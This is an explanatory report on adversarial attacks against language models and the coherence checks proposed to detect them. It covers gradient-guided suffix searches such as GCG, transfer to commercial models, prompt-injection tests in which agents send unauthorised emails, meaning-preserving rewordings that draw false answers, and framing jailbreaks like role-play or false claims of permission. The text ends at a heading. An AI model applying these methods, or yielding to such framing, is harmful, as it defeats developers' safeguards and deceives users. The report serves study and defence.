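# Adversarial tokens and phrasing in language models, and the semantic-coherence checks proposed against them

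## What is an adversarial input, and what would it mean to check its coherence?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. By repeating that prediction, it can answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. An adversarial input is text that someone has chosen so that the model gives an output its developer or user did not intend. Some adversarial inputs contain strings of symbols that no person would write, while others are ordinary, well-formed sentences. Researchers have tried to detect both kinds with semantic-coherence checks, which test whether the input, or the set of answers it produces, is coherent in meaning. The term covers several different measurements.

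### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary by counting. Byte-pair encoding, one widely used method, starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words in pieces, so a tokenizer whose sample lacked "lower" can still represent it as "low" plus "er". Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, so the model will compute an output even for a list of unrelated fragments, and automated attacks exploit this.

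The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. Other models produce a single embedding for a whole sentence or prompt. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, so a program can use the distance between two embeddings to measure roughly how much the texts differ in meaning.

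From the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text:

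P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Perplexity, a common score for how surprising a model finds a text, comes from averaging the logarithms of these same probabilities.

Many tasks reduce to comparing a few next-token probabilities. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin put it into a prompt that ends with "is:", compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", and take the more probable word as the answer. Every token in the prompt can change both probabilities, so to change the answer, an attacker only has to find text that reverses their order.

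A model trained only to predict text will continue a request as readily as answer it, so developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in enormous quantities of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Instruction tuning does the same with requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, the model receives a prompt with two possible continuations, one of which people have marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely. In one of the textbook's examples, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted continuation is a refusal that calls embezzlement a felony, and the rejected one begins an explanation of fake expense reports. Training raises the probability of words of refusal after requests like those in the data, but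 it doesn't add a separate rule about embezzlement, so a refusal depends on the preceding text in the same way as any other output.

### Token attacks and phrasing attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The word "modified" suits research on images, where an attacker can change a photograph so slightly that no viewer notices. In text, however, every changed token is visible to a reader. An attacker can also write the whole input to a language model from scratch instead of modifying an existing text.

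*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of many works that divide attacks by the level at which the attacker builds them. Its token-level category covers methods that search over individual tokens, and its prompt-level category covers attacks that operate on meaning or instructions and read more naturally. This report uses two similar terms. A token attack works through particular tokens that an automated search has found, often as an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request. A phrasing attack is fluent and works through how the request is worded or framed.

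Suppose a website uses a language model to label film reviews positive or negative, and a film's publicist wants a bad review labeled positive. In a token attack, the publicist runs a program that tries thousands of endings for "The film was dull" until one, perhaps "lantern ;; sevenfold cheese" (an invented string with no known effect), changes the label to positive. In a phrasing attack, the publicist rewrites the review as "I expected to love this film, and for its first five minutes I did." A human reader still takes this as a complaint, but a weak classifier might label it positive because of the word "love".

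The line between token attacks and phrasing attacks is blurry. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can add constraints to an automated search, such as sufficiently low perplexity, so that the result need not look like gibberish. They also describe attackers who use one language model to write fluent prompts against another, so an automated attack is not necessarily a token attack. A request in Morse code is neither fluent nor the product of a search, so it fits neither class well. *SoK*, a systematic review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), allows an attack to have several labels because one method can combine several mechanisms. The token/phrasing distinction is still useful here because it predicts, at least roughly, which checks have something to detect.

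### What the attacker obtains

Attacks also differ in their outcome, and the outcome decides what a defender could hope to notice in the answer.

An attack may simply cause a model to give a wrong answer. *SECA* (2025) treats this as a search for a rewording of a question that is coherent, equivalent to the original, and draws a false statement from the model. The user asks a legitimate question and gets a false reply that looks plausible.

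In a hijacked task, the model does the attacker's job instead of the one it was deployed for. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter built on GPT-3.5. The filter receives a lottery scam, which it should label as spam, but the attacker has added an instruction after the scam to judge some unrelated content, and the model replies "Not spam". A filter that scans outputs for harmful content would have no reason to stop this reply, because it is not offensive and breaks no usage policy. The attack is possible because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models do not receive instructions and data through separate channels. The developer's instruction and the email arrive as one sequence of tokens.

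A jailbreak makes the model produce what it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, whereas in a hijacking through an email or web page the user is often the victim. Jailbreaks also dominate the research. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of how the literature classifies attacks, counts 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking across 712 papers, compared with 472 mentions across 192 papers of prompt injection, its term for planting instructions in outside material such as files and web pages. Evidence that a check catches jailbreaks is therefore much easier to find than evidence that it catches hijacked tasks or induced errors.

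An attack's method and its outcome vary independently. The same audit records them separately because GCG, a well-known automated search for adversarial suffixes, can produce a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A fluent rewording can also produce any of these outcomes.

### Three things called coherence

"Semantic coherence" can refer to a property of the text as language, to how usual its content is, or to how the model behaves when someone rewords the prompt. Papers do not always specify which. The film reviews show that the three can differ widely.

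*Fluency* is whether the text reads as natural language. The review with "lantern ;; sevenfold cheese" on the end fails, and a program can detect this because a language model gives such a sequence a very low probability. The rewritten review passes. A fluency test could therefore expose many token attacks, at least when the attacker hasn't tried to hide them, but not phrasing attacks, which use fluent text. *SECA* has a language model propose the rewordings and counts them all as coherent, because a system trained on human writing tends to write coherently. Every attack it finds has therefore met a standard of fluency before the target model sees it. A fluency test could also wrongly flag harmless text that is not prose, such as computer code or a part number.

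*Typicality* is whether the content resembles the requests people ordinarily make. A typicality check might compare a prompt's embedding with those of known harmless prompts, or train a classifier on examples of harmless and adversarial prompts. Hong and colleagues list embeddings and statistical features of the text among the means of screening prompts before the model answers. Such a check can expose some fluent attacks. An email that contains directions for whoever is sorting the mail is grammatical but odd, and so is a short question inside a page of invented rules and characters. The rewritten film review is not odd, so the check would let it through. The check may also flag novelists and security researchers, who send unusual prompts for good reasons. It measures distance from its own collection of examples, so its results depend a good deal on who assembled the collection.

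*Answer consistency* is whether the model's answers keep their meaning when the prompt is altered in ways that should not matter. Zhang and colleagues base their detector on the observation that attacks are more fragile than harmless prompts, because an attack has usually been tuned to one exact form and small changes can break it. If the film review is reworded as "I enjoyed only the first five minutes of this film", the classifier may well switch to negative, which suggests that the first label depended on the wording. Because the test is based on the model's behaviour, it could in principle detect both token and phrasing attacks, whatever their outcome. It cannot detect an attack that survives rewording, or an error that the model makes under every wording. Harmless requests can also fail the test, since five versions of a request for a poem will produce five different poems.

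The idea of consistency also applies to guard models, which are separate models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) calls a guard model perfectly robust if it gives the same safety label to an answer and to every paraphrase that preserves its meaning, with a score of 0.5 separating the labels. This definition concerns the stability of the labels, so a guard model could meet it and still be wrong about every paraphrase, or fail it without anyone having attacked the model.

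Any test that rewords text has to establish that the meaning stayed the same, and this is usually checked with another language model. *Guarding the Meaning* uses one to discard paraphrases whose meaning has changed, and *SECA* uses one to check whether a rewording is equivalent to the original, which requires all five of its conditions to hold. If the checking model makes a mistake, the tested model's answer may have changed only because it was asked a different question.

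An input can have all three properties and still be harmful. A plain request for help with embezzlement is fluent and resembles other requests, and a well-trained model refuses it however the user words it. Checking coherence can help show whether someone has engineered an input, but a defender needs another way to tell whether the request is harmful.

### How to score a check

Most checks score each prompt and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. The table shows invented results for a check on 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks.

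| | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of attacks that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR ∕ (P + R) (Hockenmaier, lecture slides, University of Illinois), which is 0.71 here. Some papers report plain accuracy, the share of all prompts that the check classifies correctly. That is 93.5% here, but a check that never flagged anything would score 90%.

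Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test. On 100,000 prompts that include only 100 attacks, the same check would still catch about 80 attacks, but it would also flag 4,995 harmless prompts, which lowers its precision to 1.6%. Many published tests contain a much higher proportion of attacks than a public service would be likely to meet, so their precision figures do not carry over to ordinary use.

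If the operator lowers the threshold until the check catches 95 of the 100 attacks, the check might also flag 270 of the 900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 30%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, as Google's machine-learning course explains. *AUROC* is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those with false positive rates that no operator would accept, a check with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

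*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce the unintended output. It describes the whole system, while the other measures describe the check. If 60 of the 100 attacks would succeed against an undefended model, the rate is 60%. If the system blocks every flagged prompt and 12 of the 20 missed attacks succeed, the rate falls to 12%. Comparing these rates across papers is risky. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, and argue that a success rate applies to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, sample of prompts and judge. The judge is the program that decides whether an output counts as harmful. The measured success rate changed when they had the same outputs judged again with a different description of the behaviour to look for. They also found that a low rate can mean that the model failed to carry out a disguised request,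 which is little evidence of whether it would have refused one it understood.

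## How does an automated search find tokens that change a model's output?

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the film publicist's program would have to run the classifier about six billion billion times to test every four-token ending for "The film was dull". Practical searches change one token at a time, and most use the model's own arithmetic to predict which changes are worth testing. Researchers developed this method on small text classifiers between 2017 and 2020, and in 2023 it became the basis of the best-known automated attack on chat models.

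### One round of the search

The person running the search first chooses a target output, here the label "positive", and a measure of how far the model is from producing it. The usual measure is the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the target. If the classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30, and the search looks for tokens that lower it.

The model computes its output from the tokens' embeddings, so an attacker can use calculus to work out how quickly the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each number in an embedding. These rates make up the gradient. Developers use a similar gradient in training to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers it learns, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text.

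With an image, an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates. Text doesn't allow this, because a slightly altered embedding will almost never belong to a real token. The gradient can still rank the real tokens as possible replacements. If e is the embedding of the present token, e′ the embedding of a replacement and g the gradient, then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

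where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products.

Suppose the program has added four filler tokens to the review and is looking for a token to replace the first. The numbers in this example are invented, and the embeddings have two entries instead of the hundreds or thousands in a real model. The filler token has the embedding (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient is (−1.0, 0.5). The token "cheese" has the embedding (0.6, −0.5), which differs from the filler's by (0.4, −0.6), so the estimated change in loss is 0.4 × (−1.0) + (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.70. The program calculates this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, keeps the three tokens with the lowest estimates, and runs the classifier on the review with each one in place of the filler.

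| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Estimated probability of "positive" | Probability when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | (0.6, −0.5) | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| lantern | (0.9, 0.3) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| sevenfold | (0.5, 0.0) | −0.35 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Tuesday | (−0.4, 0.6) | +0.85 | 0.04 | not tested |

The estimate ranked "cheese" first, but "lantern" did best in the test. The formula treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so the program tests its candidates before choosing. It keeps "lantern", computes a new gradient and begins another round, perhaps at a different position. If the probability of "positive" passes 0.5, the label changes. But the search can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves.

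Testing every swap at all four positions would take 200,000 runs of the classifier per round. Using the gradient takes one run forwards and one backwards through the model, after which the program tests only a few candidates. But computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. A company that offers its model only through a website or a programming interface gives outsiders black-box access, meaning they can only send text and read the replies.

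### Attacks on classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The gradient-guided swap appeared in text research in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). The main target was a neural network that read news stories character by character and sorted them into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Changing one letter in a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township, changed the network's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). The search could change up to a tenth of a story's characters, and it made the network mislabel more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones.

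Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success when replacing whole words. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding, so that the sentence would probably keep its meaning. Under these rules, the search found adversarial versions of only 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The search had worked mainly because it could produce text that no one would write.

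*HotFlip* tailored its changes to one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string, called a trigger, that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and chose each swap for its effect on the whole batch. Adding three words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The search had to exclude words that express sentiment, because it could otherwise have flipped a label by adding ordinary praise or criticism.

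In a second task, models judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. One ordinary English word, used as a trigger, made a model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced such effects to models learning known biases in the training set, where certain words tended to accompany certain labels. Triggers optimised on one model also worked on another. Single-word triggers lowered accuracy on sentences that did follow by about 89 percentage points on the two models used in the search, and by 90 points on a third model that the search had never used.

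Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used nearly the same search for a benign purpose. They wanted to know what a language model had learned in pretraining, and suspected that hand-written prompts drew out only part of it. Their program searched for tokens that raised the probability of the correct answer. On film reviews, the model RoBERTa was right 91.4% of the time with the tokens from the search and 85.2% with a prompt the researchers had written. For BERT, an older model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best string for RoBERTa was a jumble of words that the researchers thought a person would be unlikely to come up with. Incoherent text in a prompt can therefore be a sign that someone has optimised it, but it doesn't show for what purpose.

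All these early results came from models that were tiny by present standards and had not been trained to refuse requests.

### From classifiers to chat models, 2023

An attack on a classifier can target any label from a short list, but a chat model can answer a request in countless ways, so the attacker has to choose which text to make more likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted only the opening of an answer that complies with the request, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening given the request and the suffix, computed token by token.

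Zou and colleagues called their search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. "Greedy" means that it takes the best swap found in each round, and "coordinate" means that it changes one token at a time. They acknowledge that it differs from AutoPrompt in a seemingly minor detail. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tests replacements there, while GCG tests replacements from all positions in the same round.

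The difference had a large effect in an experiment where the search had to make a model produce an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and for 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta. With the same amount of computation, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% and 3%, respectively.

In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues tested whether one suffix could work for many requests. Their search added up the losses for a set of harmful requests, and they then tried the finished suffix on 100 new ones. Vicuna complied with 98% of them and Llama-2 with 84%. AutoPrompt's suffix also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. An attacker with one of these suffixes could have reused it without running another search or understanding how the search worked.

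### Why the strings look like gibberish

The loss does not reward readable text. The search will choose a swap that makes the target slightly more probable over one that would complete a sentence, and it makes each swap without planning the phrase around it. The vocabulary also contains punctuation, bits of computer code and fragments of words, which the search treats the same as ordinary words. Since only a minute fraction of all strings are readable, the search nearly always produces an unreadable one. It also tunes the string to one exact sequence of tokens, so small changes can stop it from working.

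An automated search can produce strings that contain recognisable fragments. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to make an AI agent send an unauthorised email. One successful string included a fragment that resembled an acknowledgement followed by the name of an email command. This fragment apparently meant roughly the right thing to the model, although the tokens around it had no evident meaning.

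According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), simple heuristics can easily detect ungrammatical triggers like those that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019. Some methods since then, such as the one in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), therefore also aim for strings that read naturally.

### Transfer to other models

The 2023 paper became famous for its results on commercial models, whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna models, in one case together with Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They then sent 388 harmful requests with these suffixes to five commercial systems. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

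| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the most striking numbers, but it counts a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked. That is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates how well any one string transfers. Zou and colleagues also scored PaLM 2 leniently, drawing eight answers to each request and counting a success if any of them complied. They suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They also noticed that a longer search could reduce transfer, which improved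 during the first half of one search and then declined as the suffix became more closely fitted to the models used to optimise it.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models and found much less transfer. They used a guard model to identify harmful answers and measured how much adding a suffix increased their share. Suffixes from Zou and colleagues' best combinations of source models worked on some targets and failed on others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

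They attribute the resistance to preference alignment, which the resistant models had gone through. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers, such as Vicuna, refused many plain requests, but adding a suffix easily got them to comply. The resistant models were hard to attack even with suffixes optimised on them directly. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

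That seems inconsistent with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported on the smaller Llama-2 model. The two groups used different requests and different judges, which may explain part of the gap. Chance probably explains some of it too, because the search's results vary widely from run to run. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes jointly on both Llama-2 models, and two of the three drew no harmful answers from either model. It therefore takes many runs to show how easily an attacker would find a weakness, although a single successful string is enough to prove that the weakness exists.

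Similarity between models seems to help predict whether adversarial strings will transfer between them, but only within a model family. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same harmful prompts internally. Among models of one family, greater similarity went with more transfer (rank correlation 0.91), but between families the correlation was weakly negative (−0.34). Similarity therefore does not explain why strings sometimes transfer from one developer's models to another's.

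### How newer models fare

Recent tests suggest that transfer to leading commercial models has dropped sharply. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that DSN, which it classes as a transferable white-box attack, succeeded on 88% of single attempts against GPT-3.5, 11% against GPT-4o and 1.67% against Claude Sonnet 4. But a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence about how another will perform. Adaptive, an attack in the same class, succeeded on 4.5% of single attempts against GPT-4o and 11.9% against Claude Sonnet 4, and repeated attempts raised its rate on Claude Sonnet 4 to 44%.

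Hofer and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, which covers prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Their agents worked in a simulated environment with email, banking, travel booking and workplace messaging. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction, such as sending a particular email, so software could check the result without a judge. GCG added tokens before and after the instruction. They ran the search on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the agent using that model carried out the instruction in about 24% of trials.

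Hofer and colleagues measured transfer by taking strings that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and trying them on seven other models. The success rate ranged from about 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models. It was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for strings optimised on many tasks at once. The commercial models all date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

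These low rates do not show that the commercial models themselves have become immune. Meade and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has patched its model against known suffixes or placed filters around it. Outsiders also cannot run the gradient search directly on such a model, so they do not know how well it would resist one.

Researchers can run that test on open models, and the results vary widely. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three of them. It succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For requests to write harmful code, the rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models come from different developers and differ in training,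 so size may not be the cause. They also kept the searches short to save computation, so longer searches might succeed more often, including on GPT-OSS-20B.

The same study gives a reason to distrust some older success rates. Many papers have counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even though such an answer can be useless to the attacker. By that method, GCG succeeded on 93.3% of requests with the smallest model, about 31 percentage points more than when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

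Hofer and colleagues also found that the gradient may matter less than the method's history suggests. They replaced GCG's gradient-based candidates with random ones and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, in two of their four simulated settings, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the original in about 25%. In the film review example, the program would test random tokens instead of the three with the best estimates, and still keep whichever raised the probability most. An attacker can run this random search without the model's weights if they can measure how close each attempt comes to the target. Hiding the weights may therefore protect a model less than GCG's use of gradients suggests.

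A search can also work on whole phrases. In the same experiments, Hofer and colleagues had one language model write an instruction in fluent English, read the agent's response and revise the wording. This method needs only the agent's replies. It succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice the rate for GCG. On GPT-5 it succeeded in 4.7% of trials, while GCG strings from the open models succeeded in less than 1%. The GPT-5 comparison favours the fluent method because that method could test its drafts on GPT-5. However, only the fluent method produced text that a fluency test would have no obvious reason to flag.

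## How can fluent, ordinary wording change a model's output?

A typo, a synonym or an extra line break can change a language model's answer, even when nobody intends an attack. Researchers have measured this sensitivity on exam questions and classification tasks. Someone who wants a particular output can exploit it by searching for a wording that works or by presenting the request in a more favourable light.

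### Typos, synonyms and layout

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, altered a model's instructions but not the material it works on. With the film-review classifier, that would mean changing the sentence that asks for a label but not the reviews. One bad instruction can then spoil the labels of every review.

The researchers altered prompts in four ways. At the character level, they misspelled words. At the word level, they replaced words with synonyms or other words that fitted the context. At the sentence level, they added an irrelevant statement or a random string of letters and digits to the end. At the semantic level, they wrote instructions in six languages and translated them into English, to imitate how speakers of those languages might phrase a request. The resulting 4,788 prompts covered 13 datasets and eight tasks, including sentiment analysis,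 translation and mathematics.

Zhu and colleagues measured the relative loss in performance, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% correct has lost 25%. Word-level changes caused the largest average losses, 31% and 33% for the two methods they tried. Misspellings caused losses of 17% to 21%, translated phrasing 22%, and added sentences 11% to 12%. Losses varied far more between models than between kinds of change. Vicuna lost 69% on average and Llama-2-13B-chat 51%, against 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low, because the researchers could not afford to run the search on GPT-4 and reused prompts they had tuned on ChatGPT.

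These losses are also larger than accidental changes would cause, since the word- and character-level programs searched for the most damaging edits. The edits mostly preserved the prompts' meaning. In a human check, at least 85% of participants found the altered prompts acceptable, and the conclusions held when Zhu and colleagues excluded the unacceptable ones.

The models in that study are now old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. It used fixed types of change instead of a search against each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

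| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger and newer models are still sensitive to typos, which lowered GPT-5's score about as much as that of a model with 8 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly any steadier, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes only from 2.79 points to 2.38. These losses are unlikely to come from changes in the questions' meaning. In a check by a model judge, with human annotators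 reviewing the riskiest changes, 99.8% of the sampled prompts kept all the crucial information.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change, because some change from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation in correctness occurred between versions of the prompt for the same question. The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These figures are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate that effect from the model's own randomness.

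Paraphrasing appears to have little effect on scores in the table, except for GPT-5. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found a much larger effect when they had a model replace words with synonyms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, 23 models lost an average of 7.7 points. Changing the grammar while keeping the words, for example from active to passive, lowered scores by only 1.6 points.

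Some of that larger loss probably comes from damaged questions. Kostić and colleagues told the program to preserve technical terms, but in their example it changed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to a "ladder of necessities". Even a student who knew the theory might hesitate over that answer. They also report that larger models lost more on MMLU, but the smallest model had scored only 13% to begin with, so its score could not fall far. On reading comprehension and clinical questions, larger models tended to be steadier.

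Familiarity with the original wording could also explain part of the losses. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models did worse on paraphrased questions. These drops were somewhat more common on older benchmarks, whose questions the models may have seen in training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

An attacker needs only one wording that works, so a model's average score over many rewordings is of limited interest to them. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.4% on the worst. An attacker could search for such a wording deliberately.

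### Searching for a rewording that produces a false answer

*SECA* treats this as an optimisation problem. The researchers take a multiple-choice question, choose the wrong option that the model finds most likely, and look for a text x that solves

maximise log P(wrong option | x), provided that x is equivalent to the original question and x is coherent.

The equivalence constraint requires that the original and reworded questions imply each other, and that the reworded one add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. This is stricter than similarity. If the original asks for p in 24 = 2p, asking which number gives 24 when doubled qualifies as a rewording. Asking for p in 24 = 3p is very similar to the original but doesn't qualify, because the answer is different.

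In each round, a language model rewrites the best questions found so far, and its output is treated as coherent. The program keeps the rewordings that make the wrong option more probable, and a stronger model then discards any that fail an equivalence check. The rest go into the next round. Like the searches for adversarial suffixes, the procedure moves step by step towards a target output, but each step rewrites the whole question. It requires the target model's answer probabilities but not access to its weights.

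The researchers tested seven models on 347 MMLU questions for which every model had originally given the correct option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of 30 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original question | GCG | SECA rewording |
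|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2 | 6.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 9.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 0.6 | 36.9 |

The two Llama models often failed on the original wording when given 30 chances to go wrong, so the rewording itself accounts for an increase of 18 to 32 points in the failure rate across the three models. Two small commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions in most subjects, and rewording generally raised this by at least 20 points. Rewording had less effect in subjects that mainly test recall, such as law. GCG did worse than no attack because its initial gibberish suffix lowered the probability of the chosen wrong answer so much that the search never raised it back to its original level.

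The successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and to use a wider vocabulary, which is consistent with the damage synonyms did in the other studies. They were no less fluent than the originals when the researchers measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and counted only the excess over 60. The average excess was 1.08 for the original questions, between 0.33 and 1.06 for the rewordings, and between about 308 and 1,255 for GCG.

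The evidence that the rewordings kept their meaning is weaker. *SECA* reports no equivalence errors, but the same model had approved the rewordings during the search and then scored them. When two people reviewed a sample of its decisions, one disagreed with about 23% of its approvals and the other with about 32%. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have changed the question slightly. The experiments also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

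### Framing a request

A person who wants a model to break its rules has more freedom than *SECA* allows, because the prompt can add claims, characters or a story to the request. In the request for help with embezzlement, the user could make a *claim of permission* by saying they are an auditor with authority to test the company's controls. In *role-play*, the user gives the model a character, perhaps a crooked accountant, whose habits conflict with the model's training. *Persuasion* applies social pressure through praise, an appeal to an expert or a reminder of what the model has already agreed to. With a *change of genre*, the user asks for the same information as a scene in a novel or an exercise in a contest.

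These categories overlap. For example, calling a real break-in a hacking contest changes the genre and also implies permission. The evidence for them is uneven. Controlled experiments have tested persuasion, and investigators have found claims of permission in the records of real attackers, but fictional scenarios appear in *SECA* mainly as a known family of jailbreaks that it excludes. A model that gives a false answer because the user asked for one has followed its instructions, so *SECA* does not count the answer as an error. In a jailbreak, however, that compliance can be what the attacker wants.

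### The persuasion experiments

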